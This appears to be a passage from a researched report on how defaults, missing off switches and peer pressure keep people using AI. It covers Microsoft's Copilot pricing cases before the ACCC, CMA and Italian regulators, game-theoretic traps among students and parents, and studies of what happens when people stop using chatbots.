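In an earlier version of their paper, Allcott and colleagues reported that making people choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the trouble of switching wasn't what kept most people with Google. But many people whose default became Bing didn't switch back, though few of them would have picked it if asked. The researchers think these people weren't paying attention. People who were paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and many wanted to keep it. In ProMarket, the researchers explain that Google is better than Bing,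 but by less than people think. In their model, Bing's share would double if inattention, mistaken beliefs and the trouble of switching all disappeared.

If AI features work the same way, a pop-up asking "Do you want Copilot?" would change little, because most people would keep what they have. A fortnight without Copilot might change more minds. The comparison is loose, though, because turning off Copilot leaves people with no replacement, unlike switching from Google to another search engine. Microsoft could test this by asking a random sample of customers to choose, with neither answer preselected. If many said no, the default must be keeping Copilot on for a lot of people who don't want it.

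### AI summaries in Google Search

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the AI summaries in Search as a core feature that users cannot turn off. They appear whenever Google's systems determine that generative AI would be especially helpful. After each search, a user can select the "Web" filter to remove the summary, but this also removes everything else that isn't a text link.

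The filter is a poor substitute for a switch because people have to select it again for each search. If Ruth's father searched 20 times a day and took two seconds to click it each time, he would spend about four hours a year removing summaries. Scrolling past them is quicker, so he will probably do that instead and read a line or two as he scrolls.

Engadget's *How to turn off Google's AI Overviews in web searches* describes a one-time change that sends every search in the Chrome browser straight to the Web results. The article reports that this method was hard to find. Googling how to turn off the AI summaries in Chrome brought up a Google support page about an earlier, experimental version, and the switch on that page doesn't remove the summaries from ordinary searches. Someone who follows those instructions could reasonably think the switch is broken.

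On a phone, the summary also leads into a chatbot. A user who taps "Show more" can type a follow-up question, and the conversation continues from the original search. Ruth's father could have his first conversation with a chatbot this way without deciding to try one.

By mid-2026 Google was changing the settings for Search and several other services, so these steps may change too.

### Copilot in Word, Excel and Outlook

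Microsoft gives separate instructions for different versions of its apps. The table covers people who sign in with a personal account.

| Where | How to turn Copilot off | What the change covers | What else the user loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint on a computer | Clear a checkbox in the app's options, then restart the app | One app on one device | Nothing |
| Outlook, except the classic Windows version | Use a switch in the settings | Outlook on all devices with the same account | Nothing |
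| Apps without a checkbox | Change the account's privacy settings | All the apps | Suggested replies, text predictions, slide design ideas and automatic image descriptions |

If Ruth uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on both a laptop and a desktop computer, she has to clear six checkboxes to turn Copilot off, one for each app on each computer. This also turns it off for anyone who borrows her laptop. Removing the Copilot icon from the toolbar leaves the assistant available through other menus. The phone and web versions of these apps have no checkbox, and Microsoft refers their users to the privacy settings.

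The privacy settings take fewer steps but remove other features along with Copilot. Someone who wants no AI at all may be glad to lose suggested replies too, but a person who only dislikes the chatbot would lose unrelated tools, and blind readers of her documents might be left without image descriptions.

Microsoft built a single switch in Outlook that turns AI off on both a person's phone and their laptop, but in Word they have to turn it off separately on every computer. The Outlook switch shows that this repeated work isn't technically necessary.

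Employees may not be able to remove Copilot by themselves. At Purdue University in Indiana, full removal starts with a request to the support team, according to the university's *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps*. An administrator then adds the employee's account to a group for which the Copilot Chat button is disabled. The change can take up to 24 hours. The employee is also supposed to change the settings in each app.

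### The cheaper plan behind the cancel button

Turning Copilot off doesn't make the subscription cheaper. A customer who wants to pay less has to switch to a different plan. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court, alleging that it had hidden such a plan from customers.

Microsoft had added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia a year earlier, raising the annual price from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family. It told existing subscribers in two emails and a blog post. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* alleges that these messages gave subscribers the impression that they had to either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

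Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot. But they could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" in their account and continuing to the next page. Few people who want to keep using Word would think to look there. The ACCC learned about the plan partly from customers who came across it while cancelling.

The ACCC says this affected about 2.7 million people. If they all paid annually and renewed once at the new price, they paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra in total, depending on how many had each plan. The ACCC believes many would have chosen Classic if they had known about it, and is asking the court for penalties and compensation.

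Microsoft (2025) apologised in November, writing that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. It emailed subscribers and offered to refund the price difference to those who switched to Classic by the end of the year. Anyone who ignored the email stayed on the more expensive plan and got no refund. If inattention was why people hadn't looked for a cheaper plan, many of them probably missed the refund as well. The number who did switch would still give a minimum for how many people preferred the old plan once they knew about it.

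Microsoft has been less apologetic in court. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft admits neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned Classic, but argues that it didn't have to mention the plan. Microsoft says Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary plan with no further AI updates, meant for people who had already started to cancel. It also argues that software subscribers pay for new features as they arrive, so Copilot was part of what they had signed up for. It points out that the emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a separate blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.

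Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments. Even if subscribers expect new features, a message that sets out their choices can mislead them by omitting a cheaper one. That also seems right to me on an ordinary reading, because nobody would learn from an invitation to "manage" a subscription that the old price is still available. The court had not decided the case when Maddocks published its analysis on 20 July 2026.

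### Investigations in Italy and Britain

Two European regulators began examining the same change in the summer of 2026. In June, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had explained the change clearly enough. It is concerned that Microsoft moved customers to a more expensive plan unless they withdrew, which may count as an aggressive commercial practice as well as a failure to inform.

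Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on 27 July. On its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA says it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. In Britain, the annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft no longer sells Classic to new customers, so new subscribers can't get the lower price.

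All three cases are about what Microsoft told its customers. If the regulators win, people may get money back and clearer emails, but not a right to buy Word without AI. The ACCC warns that Microsoft entirely controls which plans it offers and at what prices. Britain's new rules on subscription contracts won't take effect until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

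A separate British inquiry could go further for businesses. The CMA must decide by February 2027 whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. The inquiry includes Copilot features used with Word, Excel and similar apps, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. It doesn't cover software for private individuals.

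### Why companies turn AI on for everyone

Companies have a reasonable case for turning new features on by default. Most people don't explore menus, so if a useful feature is off by default, many who would have liked it will never find it. Microsoft told administrators in *Updated UI for Copilot Chat entry point in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* that it is moving the Copilot button from the toolbar into the document to make it easier to find. Google gives a related reason for not letting people turn off its AI summaries. In an FAQ reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews*, it says it tested them extensively to learn where generative AI helps most.

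The search engine experiment gives this case some support. People who tried Bing liked it more than they had expected, and the same could be true of Copilot. The retirement plan study also shows that a default can get people to do something many of them would later be glad they did.

But this argument only justifies having a feature on by default, not leaving out the off switch, because someone who has scrolled past a hundred summaries already knows they exist. The same goes for the Copilot button. Office Watch's *Microsoft buries the Copilot button and floats a nag in its place* criticizes the new floating icon because it sits over every document and users can shrink it but not turn it off. Collab365's *Microsoft lets users move the Copilot button in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* reports that, after complaints, Microsoft decided to let people move the button back to the toolbar. It adds that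 most people didn't know how to use the tool. If so, making the button more visible wouldn't have helped them much.

People don't necessarily depend on a feature just because they can't remove it. Defaults probably matter more when reliance is beginning, because they can lead people to use a feature for the first time without deciding to. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, using AI once made people more likely to use it again, but it is unknown whether a button in Word has the same effect over months. Microsoft could test this by leaving Copilot off for a random half of its new customers and comparing how both groups write without it a year later.

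The argument about discovery also does little to justify charging people more by default. Microsoft gave existing British subscribers Copilot at no extra cost until their next renewal, which amounted to a free trial. It could then have asked whether they wanted to keep it. By then, Ruth might have had months to decide whether Copilot was worth another £25 a year.

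## Why do people who would rather not use AI use it anyway?

Some people use AI they would rather do without because other people's use would put them at a disadvantage if they abstained. An off switch wouldn't help them, since a student who turns AI off on her own laptop still competes with classmates who leave it on. The best evidence comes from parents, who would pay more for a chatbot for their teenager when more other teenagers have one. About half of these parents would prefer that no student used AI.

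### The trap in numbers

Suppose Ruth's nephew can write his history essays with or without AI. If he uses it, he loses 2 points in learning, whatever his classmates do. If he is the only one in his class to use it, he also gains 3 points by getting ahead of them. If everyone else uses it and he doesn't, he loses 3 points by falling behind. If they all use it, nobody gets ahead and they each lose 2 points in learning.

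| | Classmates don't use AI | Classmates use AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He doesn't use AI | 0 | −3 |
| He uses AI | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |

Using AI leaves him 1 point better off whether his classmates avoid it (1 instead of 0) or use it (−2 instead of −3). They face the same choice, so everyone uses it and ends up with −2, although they would all have had 0 if nobody had used it. This collective trap can occur even if nobody in the class is lazy or misinformed.

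Learning more about the harm might not get people to stop using AI. If the nephew found out that using AI lowers his learning by 2.5 points, he would still be half a point better off using it, whether or not his classmates did. But everyone in the class would be losing 2.5 points, so he would have more reason to want a ban. He would stop on his own only if the loss rose above 3 points.

With slightly different numbers, the trap is easier to escape. Suppose getting ahead is worth only 1 point to him, because his marks are already good. If he were the only one using AI, he would end up at −1, so he wouldn't start, though he would still join in if everyone else did. If nobody in the class used AI, a promise among friends might be enough to keep it that way. With the original numbers, each of them would gain by breaking the promise, so they would need a teacher to enforce it.

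### What parents would pay

In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trap among parents of 13- to 18-year-olds. Their two main experiments covered 1,992 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, recruited through a website that pays research participants. The best-known results come from the first, with 993 American parents.

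Parents stated the most money they would give up for a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. The researchers randomly picked one parent in 100 whose answer would count, then drew a random sum of money. If the parent's stated amount was higher than that sum, the parent received the subscription. Otherwise, the parent received the money.

Under these rules, people do best if they answer honestly. Suppose a mother values the subscription at $25. If she says $40 and the draw is $30, she gets a subscription worth $25 to her instead of $30 in cash. If she says $10 and the draw is $15, she gets $15 instead of the subscription she values at $25. The rules are hard to follow, though. According to *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, only 49.9% of people passed a question about them, and the researchers excluded the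 rest.

Each parent gave four prices, for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other teenagers in their state used AI. Only the price for the case closest to the actual share would count. The average price rose by $1.83 for every 10 percentage points, from roughly $17 in the 20% case to $28 in the 80% case.

Parents who see all four cases together might raise their price because they think the researchers expect it. To check this, the researchers showed another 186 parents only one case each. The average price was $17.98 when 20% of teenagers used AI and $26.02 when 80% did, a rise of 45%. The effect is therefore probably real, but it may be somewhat smaller than it appeared in the main experiment.

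Fear of falling behind is a more likely explanation than parents taking a product's popularity as a sign that it is good. When the researchers told some parents that about 40% of local teenagers used AI and others that about 80% did, both groups rated Claude Pro about equally good and were about equally likely to want a ban.

### Warning parents about the harm

In the first experiment, about half the parents read a short warning based on the Turkish school experiment, in which students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored lower on the exam. Before reading it, parents on average expected AI to improve such scores, and afterwards they expected it to lower them. Yet the price they would pay fell by only 36 cents, which could easily be chance. Among parents who had read the warning, 57% would prefer that no student used AI, compared with 44% of those who hadn't. The nephew would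 react the same way to learning that he loses 2.5 points because of AI instead of 2.

But the effect of the warning depended on what else parents had read. In the first experiment, everyone also read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. In the second, nobody read that, and the warning lowered the average price by about $4, or nearly a fifth. It also made parents about a third less responsive to other teenagers' use. In a later experiment, a stronger warning lowered the price too. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that information alone can't solve the problem. They may be right, but information can clearly reduce demand. In all these experiments, parents still offered more as use among other teenagers rose.

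### How many parents are trapped?

A minority (44%) of the parents who hadn't read the warning wanted AI gone, so this group as a whole doesn't meet the definition of a collective trap. Individual parents could still be caught in one. In the first experiment, 458 parents (46%) wanted no student to use AI but let their own teenager use it at least occasionally.

When the researchers asked these parents why, the most common kind of answer, given by 20.1%, was about keeping up with others. But about 13% allowed AI only outside schoolwork, another 13% limited or supervised its use, and 11% said they didn't control it. A father can consistently let his daughter make pictures with AI but want it kept out of her lessons. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the 20% as a minimum because short written answers leave things out. It could also be too high, because they counted answers like "AI is now so common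 that a teenager should know how to use it", which a parent could believe without feeling trapped.

It is unclear whether these parents would need a rule or just a promise to one another. If the trend in prices continued to the point where no other teenager used AI, parents would still pay about $14 on average, which suggests that many would be tempted to break an agreement. But in another experiment, most of the 200 parents said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did. They had all just read the warning, and their answers had no consequences. Both results could be true if a minority of keen parents would pay much more than the rest and so account for most of the $14 average.

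The experiments measured what parents would pay for a better chatbot, not whether they would let a child start using one. About 95% of the teenagers in the first experiment already used AI. The parents were also choosing for their children. A student or an office worker would feel the saved time and the lost practice themselves, and might respond quite differently to other people's use of AI. The results also can't show whether parents are right about the harm, because the trap depends only on what they believe.

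### Students who think their classmates cheat

Many students say they feel pressure from their peers to use AI. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,003 students at American four-year colleges and 1,533 current and incoming Dartmouth College students for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In the national sample, 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did, and 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair (Dartmouth, 2026).

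The students thought their peers used AI much more than they did, especially for cutting corners. The table shows the national sample's figures from *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026).

| Use AI to | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarise readings | 39% | 60% |
| Draft essays | 23% | 54% |
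| Get answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Copy and paste text with little editing | 8% | 50% |

Students may be hiding their own cheating, or they may overestimate everyone else's. They may also be thinking of the worst thing they have seen any classmate do. Suppose 8% of students really do copy and paste, and each student says "my peers do" if at least one of eight classmates does. The chance of that is 1 − 0.92⁸, or about 49%, almost exactly the figure in the table. But by the same rule, nearly everyone would say their peers use AI to explain concepts, and only 58% did. The idea could still be right, since cheating might be more memorable than asking for an explanation.

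Dartmouth suggests that colleges publish what students report about their own AI use, which might relieve the pressure to keep up. Whether this would work depends on the kind of trap students are in. If the nephew would use AI only when most of his classmates did, learning that few of them do could be enough to stop him. With the original numbers, he is better off using AI whatever the others do, so publishing the reports would change nothing. And if students are hiding their cheating, publishing the 8% figure would mislead honest students.

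Only 14% of incoming Dartmouth students felt they had to use AI because of their peers, compared with 40% of current students. College may create this pressure, but the incoming students answered before they arrived, so they were comparing themselves with high school classmates. The researchers plan to repeat the survey every year, and surveying the same incoming students again would help settle whether college creates the pressure.

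### Would students ban AI?

People are caught in this trap when they feel pressure to use AI but would prefer that nobody used it. The most striking figure on that preference comes from a weak source. *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026), a press release from the student social media company Fizz, reports that 55.7% of American college students would permanently ban AI. Fizz doesn't explain how it chose the students or whether it adjusted the results to match the student population. It received 9,727 answers to the first question and only 5,282 to the last. If students who dislike AI were more willing to finish a survey about it, the later results would exaggerate how common that view is.

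The title also merges two groups of students. Among those who used AI several times a day, 68% said schoolwork would be much harder without it, but only about one in five would ban it. Most support for a ban must therefore come from students who use AI less, and they may have little trouble avoiding it. Of those who wanted a ban, 35% cited environmental damage and data centres. A student could want AI banned for that reason without feeling pressure to use it.

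The heavy users who would ban AI are the most likely to be trapped into using it. Among all heavy users, 47% felt significant pressure to use AI because they feared falling behind in the job market, but Fizz doesn't report how many of them would also ban it.

### Reluctance without a trap

Students can also use AI against their better judgement because they fear falling behind their classmates. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, interviewed 23 students at a large American public university, all of whom had used AI. One student saw a member of a study group "racing ahead" with ChatGPT and felt pushed to compete. Another assumed that everyone used AI, even where the course rules forbade it, and that abstaining therefore put a student at a disadvantage.

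But students also turned to AI because they were tired, or had an assignment due in ten minutes that they still didn't understand. One put off a reading until about an hour before the deadline, knowing that AI could summarise it. That student would probably have done the same if nobody else in the class had AI, so a ban on everyone else's use would not help, though more time or an earlier start might.

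The students' secrecy could make the trap worse, because they have to guess how much others use AI. One had seen classmates dim their screens before opening ChatGPT. Students in another interview study, *The New Calculator?* (2025), were more open. Thirteen of the 26 said they talked openly about using AI, and only four were reluctant to.

One group in the study by Fu and colleagues seems to have avoided the trap on its own. A hockey player said many teammates used AI very carefully or not at all, because anyone caught misusing it would hurt the whole team. The nephew's class lacks that reason to hold back.

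### When an employer requires it

Employees may have less choice than students. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, told staff in a memo that he expected everyone to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. A former Silicon Valley worker quoted in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) said that her peers were all against AI except her friends in computer science, who were "essentially mandated to use it".

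*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found in Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024 that most employers encouraged workers to use chatbots. It reports that employers' efforts, including training and in-house chatbots, increased use.

A manager's order to use AI can become a collective trap if a performance review compares employees. The order alone isn't one, because Ruth would have to obey it even if all her colleagues disliked AI too. But suppose her agency pays a bonus to the fastest third of its staff. If everyone speeds up with AI, still only a third get the bonus, and anyone who works without AI has almost no chance of it.

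Rogelberg's *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* describes an October 2025 survey of nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28. In it, 79% thought AI makes people lazier and 62% worried that it makes them less smart, yet young people were using it more. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the research, thinks they use it anyway mainly because people prefer an immediate reward to a larger one later. If so, many would keep using AI even if their colleagues stopped. The figures are about AI in general, so they don't show how employees respond when an employer requires it.

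Work also differs from the nephew's essays because it benefits customers. If every letting agency uses AI to answer faster, no agency gets ahead, but tenants find out sooner when someone will fix the boiler. Suppose this leaves each agency 2 points worse off and its tenants 3 points better off. The agencies would all vote for a ban, but the ban would do more harm than good because tenants would lose more than the agencies gained.

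### A rule for everyone

A trapped student can't get out by being the only one to stop, but a school can change the rules for everyone. Friedler and Turner Lee (2025), in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI*, argue that, except in classes about AI, schools should forbid generative AI for essays, homework help and coding projects until researchers know how it affects learning. Raphael (2026), in *Students say AI use is rampant in the classroom*, reports that students in Long Beach, California, are performing skits and surveying classmates to persuade their school district to ban generative AI.

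A ban that many people break could leave honest students worse off than no ban. If the nephew obeys and most of his classmates don't, his outcome is close to the −3 in the table. Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students at a selective American college for *Generative AI in Higher Education*, and warn that AI rules can affect groups unequally because some comply more than others. The students Fu and colleagues interviewed thought blanket bans would just lead people to hide their AI use. They all used AI, so they had an interest in saying this, but several also described classmates routinely breaking the existing rules. A ban is easier to enforce in a supervised classroom than on homework.

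Even a ban that everyone obeyed could hurt some students. A later version of *Generative AI in Higher Education* argues that if students are right about how much AI helps them learn, a ban could do the most harm to those who would learn most from it. Suppose that in a class of 30, AI reduces learning by 2 points each for 24 students and increases it by 4 points each for the other six, perhaps because they have nobody at home to ask. Compared with everyone using AI, a ban would raise the class total by 24 points, but those six students would each lose 4. If ten students benefited instead of six, a ban would change who learns more without changing the total. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they probably differ between an essay class and a programming class.

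Schools could avoid some of this harm by changing how they mark students. If the nephew's mark depended on an exam taken without AI, he would gain nothing by using AI for his essays and would lose 2 points in learning, whatever his classmates did. Students who learn from AI could still use it at home. Several students in the interview study wanted more in-person exams and quizzes. But exams can't replace every long essay or project, and students may not notice that they are learning less, as happened in the Turkish experiment. Frequent short quizzes might help them notice sooner.

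A school could also give everyone a tutor that offers hints instead of answers. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 202 parents about two products, and 56% would ban an app that solves maths problems, while 39% would ban a structured tutor. Parents would pay more for either one as other teenagers took it up, so the pressure to keep up remained, but it might do less damage with a good tutor.

Such a tutor may arrive too late for some children. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026) argues that by the time safer products appear, children and their friends are already used to general-purpose chatbots. It cites a study of high school students in which social influence helped predict whether AI use became a habit, but the students' general attitude to AI did not.

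Many parents seem to want schools to teach AI use as well as restrict it. In Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6% of American parents of middle and high school students wanted materials on responsible AI use in all classes, though most of these parents wanted them only in limited ways. A parent could want this and still want essays written without AI.

Ruth has no teacher to set a rule for her and the rival agencies. If they all agreed to answer tenants more slowly, they could be breaking competition law.

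## What happens when people stop using AI?

Most people who agree to give up AI for a couple of weeks manage it, and they may spend a little more time with other people. Those who would find it hardest probably never agree to try. Ruth can't slow down the rival agencies, but she could stop using her own chatbot for two weeks. The best evidence on what might happen then comes from an American trial.

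### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 chatbot sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The researchers could learn about the use of other chatbots on phones only if participants reported it.

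Among the 500 people who finished the trial, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules. Of everyone assigned to the 14-day break, 70% are known to have completed it. They stood to lose an $80 bonus if they broke the rules, so people who try to stop without a reward might do worse.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a person of average loneliness would go from being lonelier than 50% of people to lonelier than 46%. The 14-day group also met people in person more often and felt better supported. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

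The trial measured how many hours people worked, not how much they got done, so its finding on working time is less reassuring than it sounds. Without a chatbot, Ruth could work her usual hours and still leave forty emails unanswered.

People may have become less lonely because they asked other people for help instead of AI, as some did when they asked their families for recipes, but only 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned anything like this, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives. Participants also rated their own loneliness and knew how long they had been asked to abstain, so some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected a break from AI to be good for them.

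Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 people answered another survey. The 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations, and reported using AI less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. People may have reported the cut they meant to make, or the records may have varied too much to show a real one. If the 14-day group had gone back to their old use, the lasting benefit would be surprising. Perhaps some of them kept up other habits from the two weeks, such as phoning a friend.

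The trial probably left out the people who depend on AI most, because nobody could join without agreeing to abstain for $40 a week. In the earlier email example, Ruth needed 20 extra minutes for a week without AI when she began using it, and 98 after she had delegated 300 emails. If she values her time at 50 cents a minute, she would have accepted the $40 in that first week, when she would have wanted only $10, but refused it fifteen weeks later, when she would have wanted $49.

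### The price of a month without AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in return for money. Each person answered yes or no to a single amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. Nobody received the money or had to go without AI, so the answers are predictions of what people would do.

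A yes or no doesn't reveal anyone's exact price, but the answers together show how refusals fall as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a curve to them, which can be written as

share who keep AI = 1 / (1 + (p / m)ᵇ)

Here p is the offer, m is the median price and b sets how quickly refusals fall. When the offer equals m, half of users refuse it and keep AI. The mean price is the area under the curve from $0 to $500, because someone whose price is $60 would keep AI at every offer below $60 and so adds 60 to the total before it is averaged over everyone.

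Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 and the median from about $3 to about $11. Working back from the 2026 figures gives a value for b of about 0.41, and a curve with these points:

| Offer for a month without AI | Share who would keep AI, according to the curve |
| --- | --- |
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

Few users' answers are close to the mean of $124.50. Half would give up AI for a month for about $11 or less, while about a quarter would refuse $200. These figures fit better with a majority who would hardly mind and a minority who would mind a great deal. If every user were badly dependent, the median should be much higher.

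The mean is also the less reliable of the two numbers. Nearly half of it comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, where the researchers tested only those two amounts. The curve implies that 18% of people would refuse $500, but only 12% of respondents did, which suggests that the mean is too high. However, cutting the curve off at $500 lowers the mean, because someone who wanted $5,000 counts as wanting $500.

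The curve also gives a rough idea of whom the abstention trial missed. The trial offered $40 a week, or about $173 a month, which about a quarter of AI users would refuse. The share may be higher among people like those in the trial, who all used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, because frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high price. But people might behave differently if they were offered real money.

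Older users wanted more than younger users who used AI as often and in similar ways. This fits the earlier suggestion that an older man with failing eyesight might miss his voice assistant more than a student would miss a chatbot.

The prices may have risen for reasons other than growing dependence. AI tools improved between the surveys, and people would want more money to give up a better tool even if they could manage without it as well as before. The two surveys also had different respondents, so they can't show that any one person's price went up.

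Even a rise in one person's price could mean either that they have lost speed or that they have found a useful tool. Suppose Ruth has a colleague who gets harder emails. Each has always taken him 8.9 minutes to write alone, and takes 4 with AI. He would want $49 to go a week without AI, the same as Ruth after 300 emails. But $39 of Ruth's price is compensation for speed she has lost, whereas he is as fast as he ever was. If he had started using AI only last month, his price would have risen from nothing to $49 with no loss of speed.

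### Four working days without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small diary study, gives some idea of how stopping affects people's work. It followed ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, through four working days without chatbots. Participants wrote an entry whenever they felt the urge to use one.

Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. Some changed their schedules or worked overtime. Others postponed tasks until the study ended or accepted lower standards. One student, for example, stopped perfecting the English in emails to a professor. Several avoided asking people for help because they feared being a burden, although two of those who did ask found people more helpful than chatbots. Participants also felt that work they had done alone was more their own.

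A short break from AI can make stopping look easier than it is, because people can postpone a task for four days but not for a year. This is true even though a short break gives them no time to regain lost speed. Even this study missed some of the difficulty, since one student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and would not have joined if one had fallen in the same week.

Some researchers have looked for physical signs of withdrawal. *Conceptualizing "Noaiphobia"* (Trabelsi, Bouchiba and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 18 Tunisian students who used AI every day wrote ten lines about how the body produces energy, first without AI and then with it. Their heart rate averaged 93 beats per minute without AI and 77 with it, and they found writing without AI much more stressful.

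But writing without AI is harder, and the students were writing about the topic for the second time. Someone who first used a chatbot that morning could react the same way. Trabelsi and colleagues accept that their design can't isolate withdrawal, and suggest testing whether the reaction is weaker in people who don't normally use AI.

### Programmers who keep tasks back

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it hard to get programmers to work without AI, even for pay. In August 2025 it began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up experienced developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done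 without AI. Another said that doing too much work without it was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber.

METR paid the developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier study. It thinks they were reluctant mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the pay cut probably contributed. Some might have submitted the same tasks for $150 an hour, in which case their reluctance could be measured in money, much as in the payment survey.

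Being unwilling to work without AI is different from being unable to. These developers typically had ten years' experience, most of it from before AI could write much code. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours without it. Those tasks might have taken the developer just as long in 2020, in which case the developer has lost no ability. METR didn't test this, but ten of its 57 developers had also taken part in the earlier study, so it could compare how long they took without AI in each. The comparison would be rough, because the developers chose their own tasks and had become more selective.

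METR's estimates of time saved are also uncertain. For the ten returning developers, tasks took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the saving was 4% and could easily be due to chance. METR thinks the real savings are probably larger, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. So dependence on AI, or simply a strong preference for it, can hide the evidence researchers need to measure either one.

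### When people have no choice

Bans and outages also affect people who would never volunteer to stop using AI, so they avoid the bias of studies that rely on volunteers. They have still been poor tests of dependence, mainly because people could switch to another tool.

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Claude Fable 5, from all customers for 19 days. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used public records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5.

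Most of the developers switched to an older Claude model within a day or so. They proposed about five changes to their projects a day during the suspension, as they had before Fable 5 came out. The share of changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance is a weak measure of quality, because the developers approved 95% of a sample of these changes themselves.

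This is good evidence that programmers can swap one strong model for another, but we can learn little from it about life without AI. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so people had hardly had time to become dependent on it. Switching may be much harder for someone attached to a particular AI companion. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that losing one can cause grief.

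A broader interruption came in April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of the month over privacy concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the output of over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain just before the ban and during its first four working days. Experienced Italian developers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing errors. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to record any output on the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT at the time often gave beginners faulty code that they couldn't correct.

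*Beyond Code* (2025) reaches a different conclusion from the same ban. Using data on 88,022 developers, it estimates that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. Investors also seem to have expected the ban to do damage, though they may have been wrong. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that the Italian firms most exposed to the technology lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed ones.

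Neither result shows how Italians would cope with a ban now. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few people had lost a skill or taken on work they couldn't do without it. GitHub Copilot still worked, and many people probably kept using ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, found a jump in Italian searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country. If many experienced developers got round the ban that way, their steady output isn't evidence that they could manage without ChatGPT.

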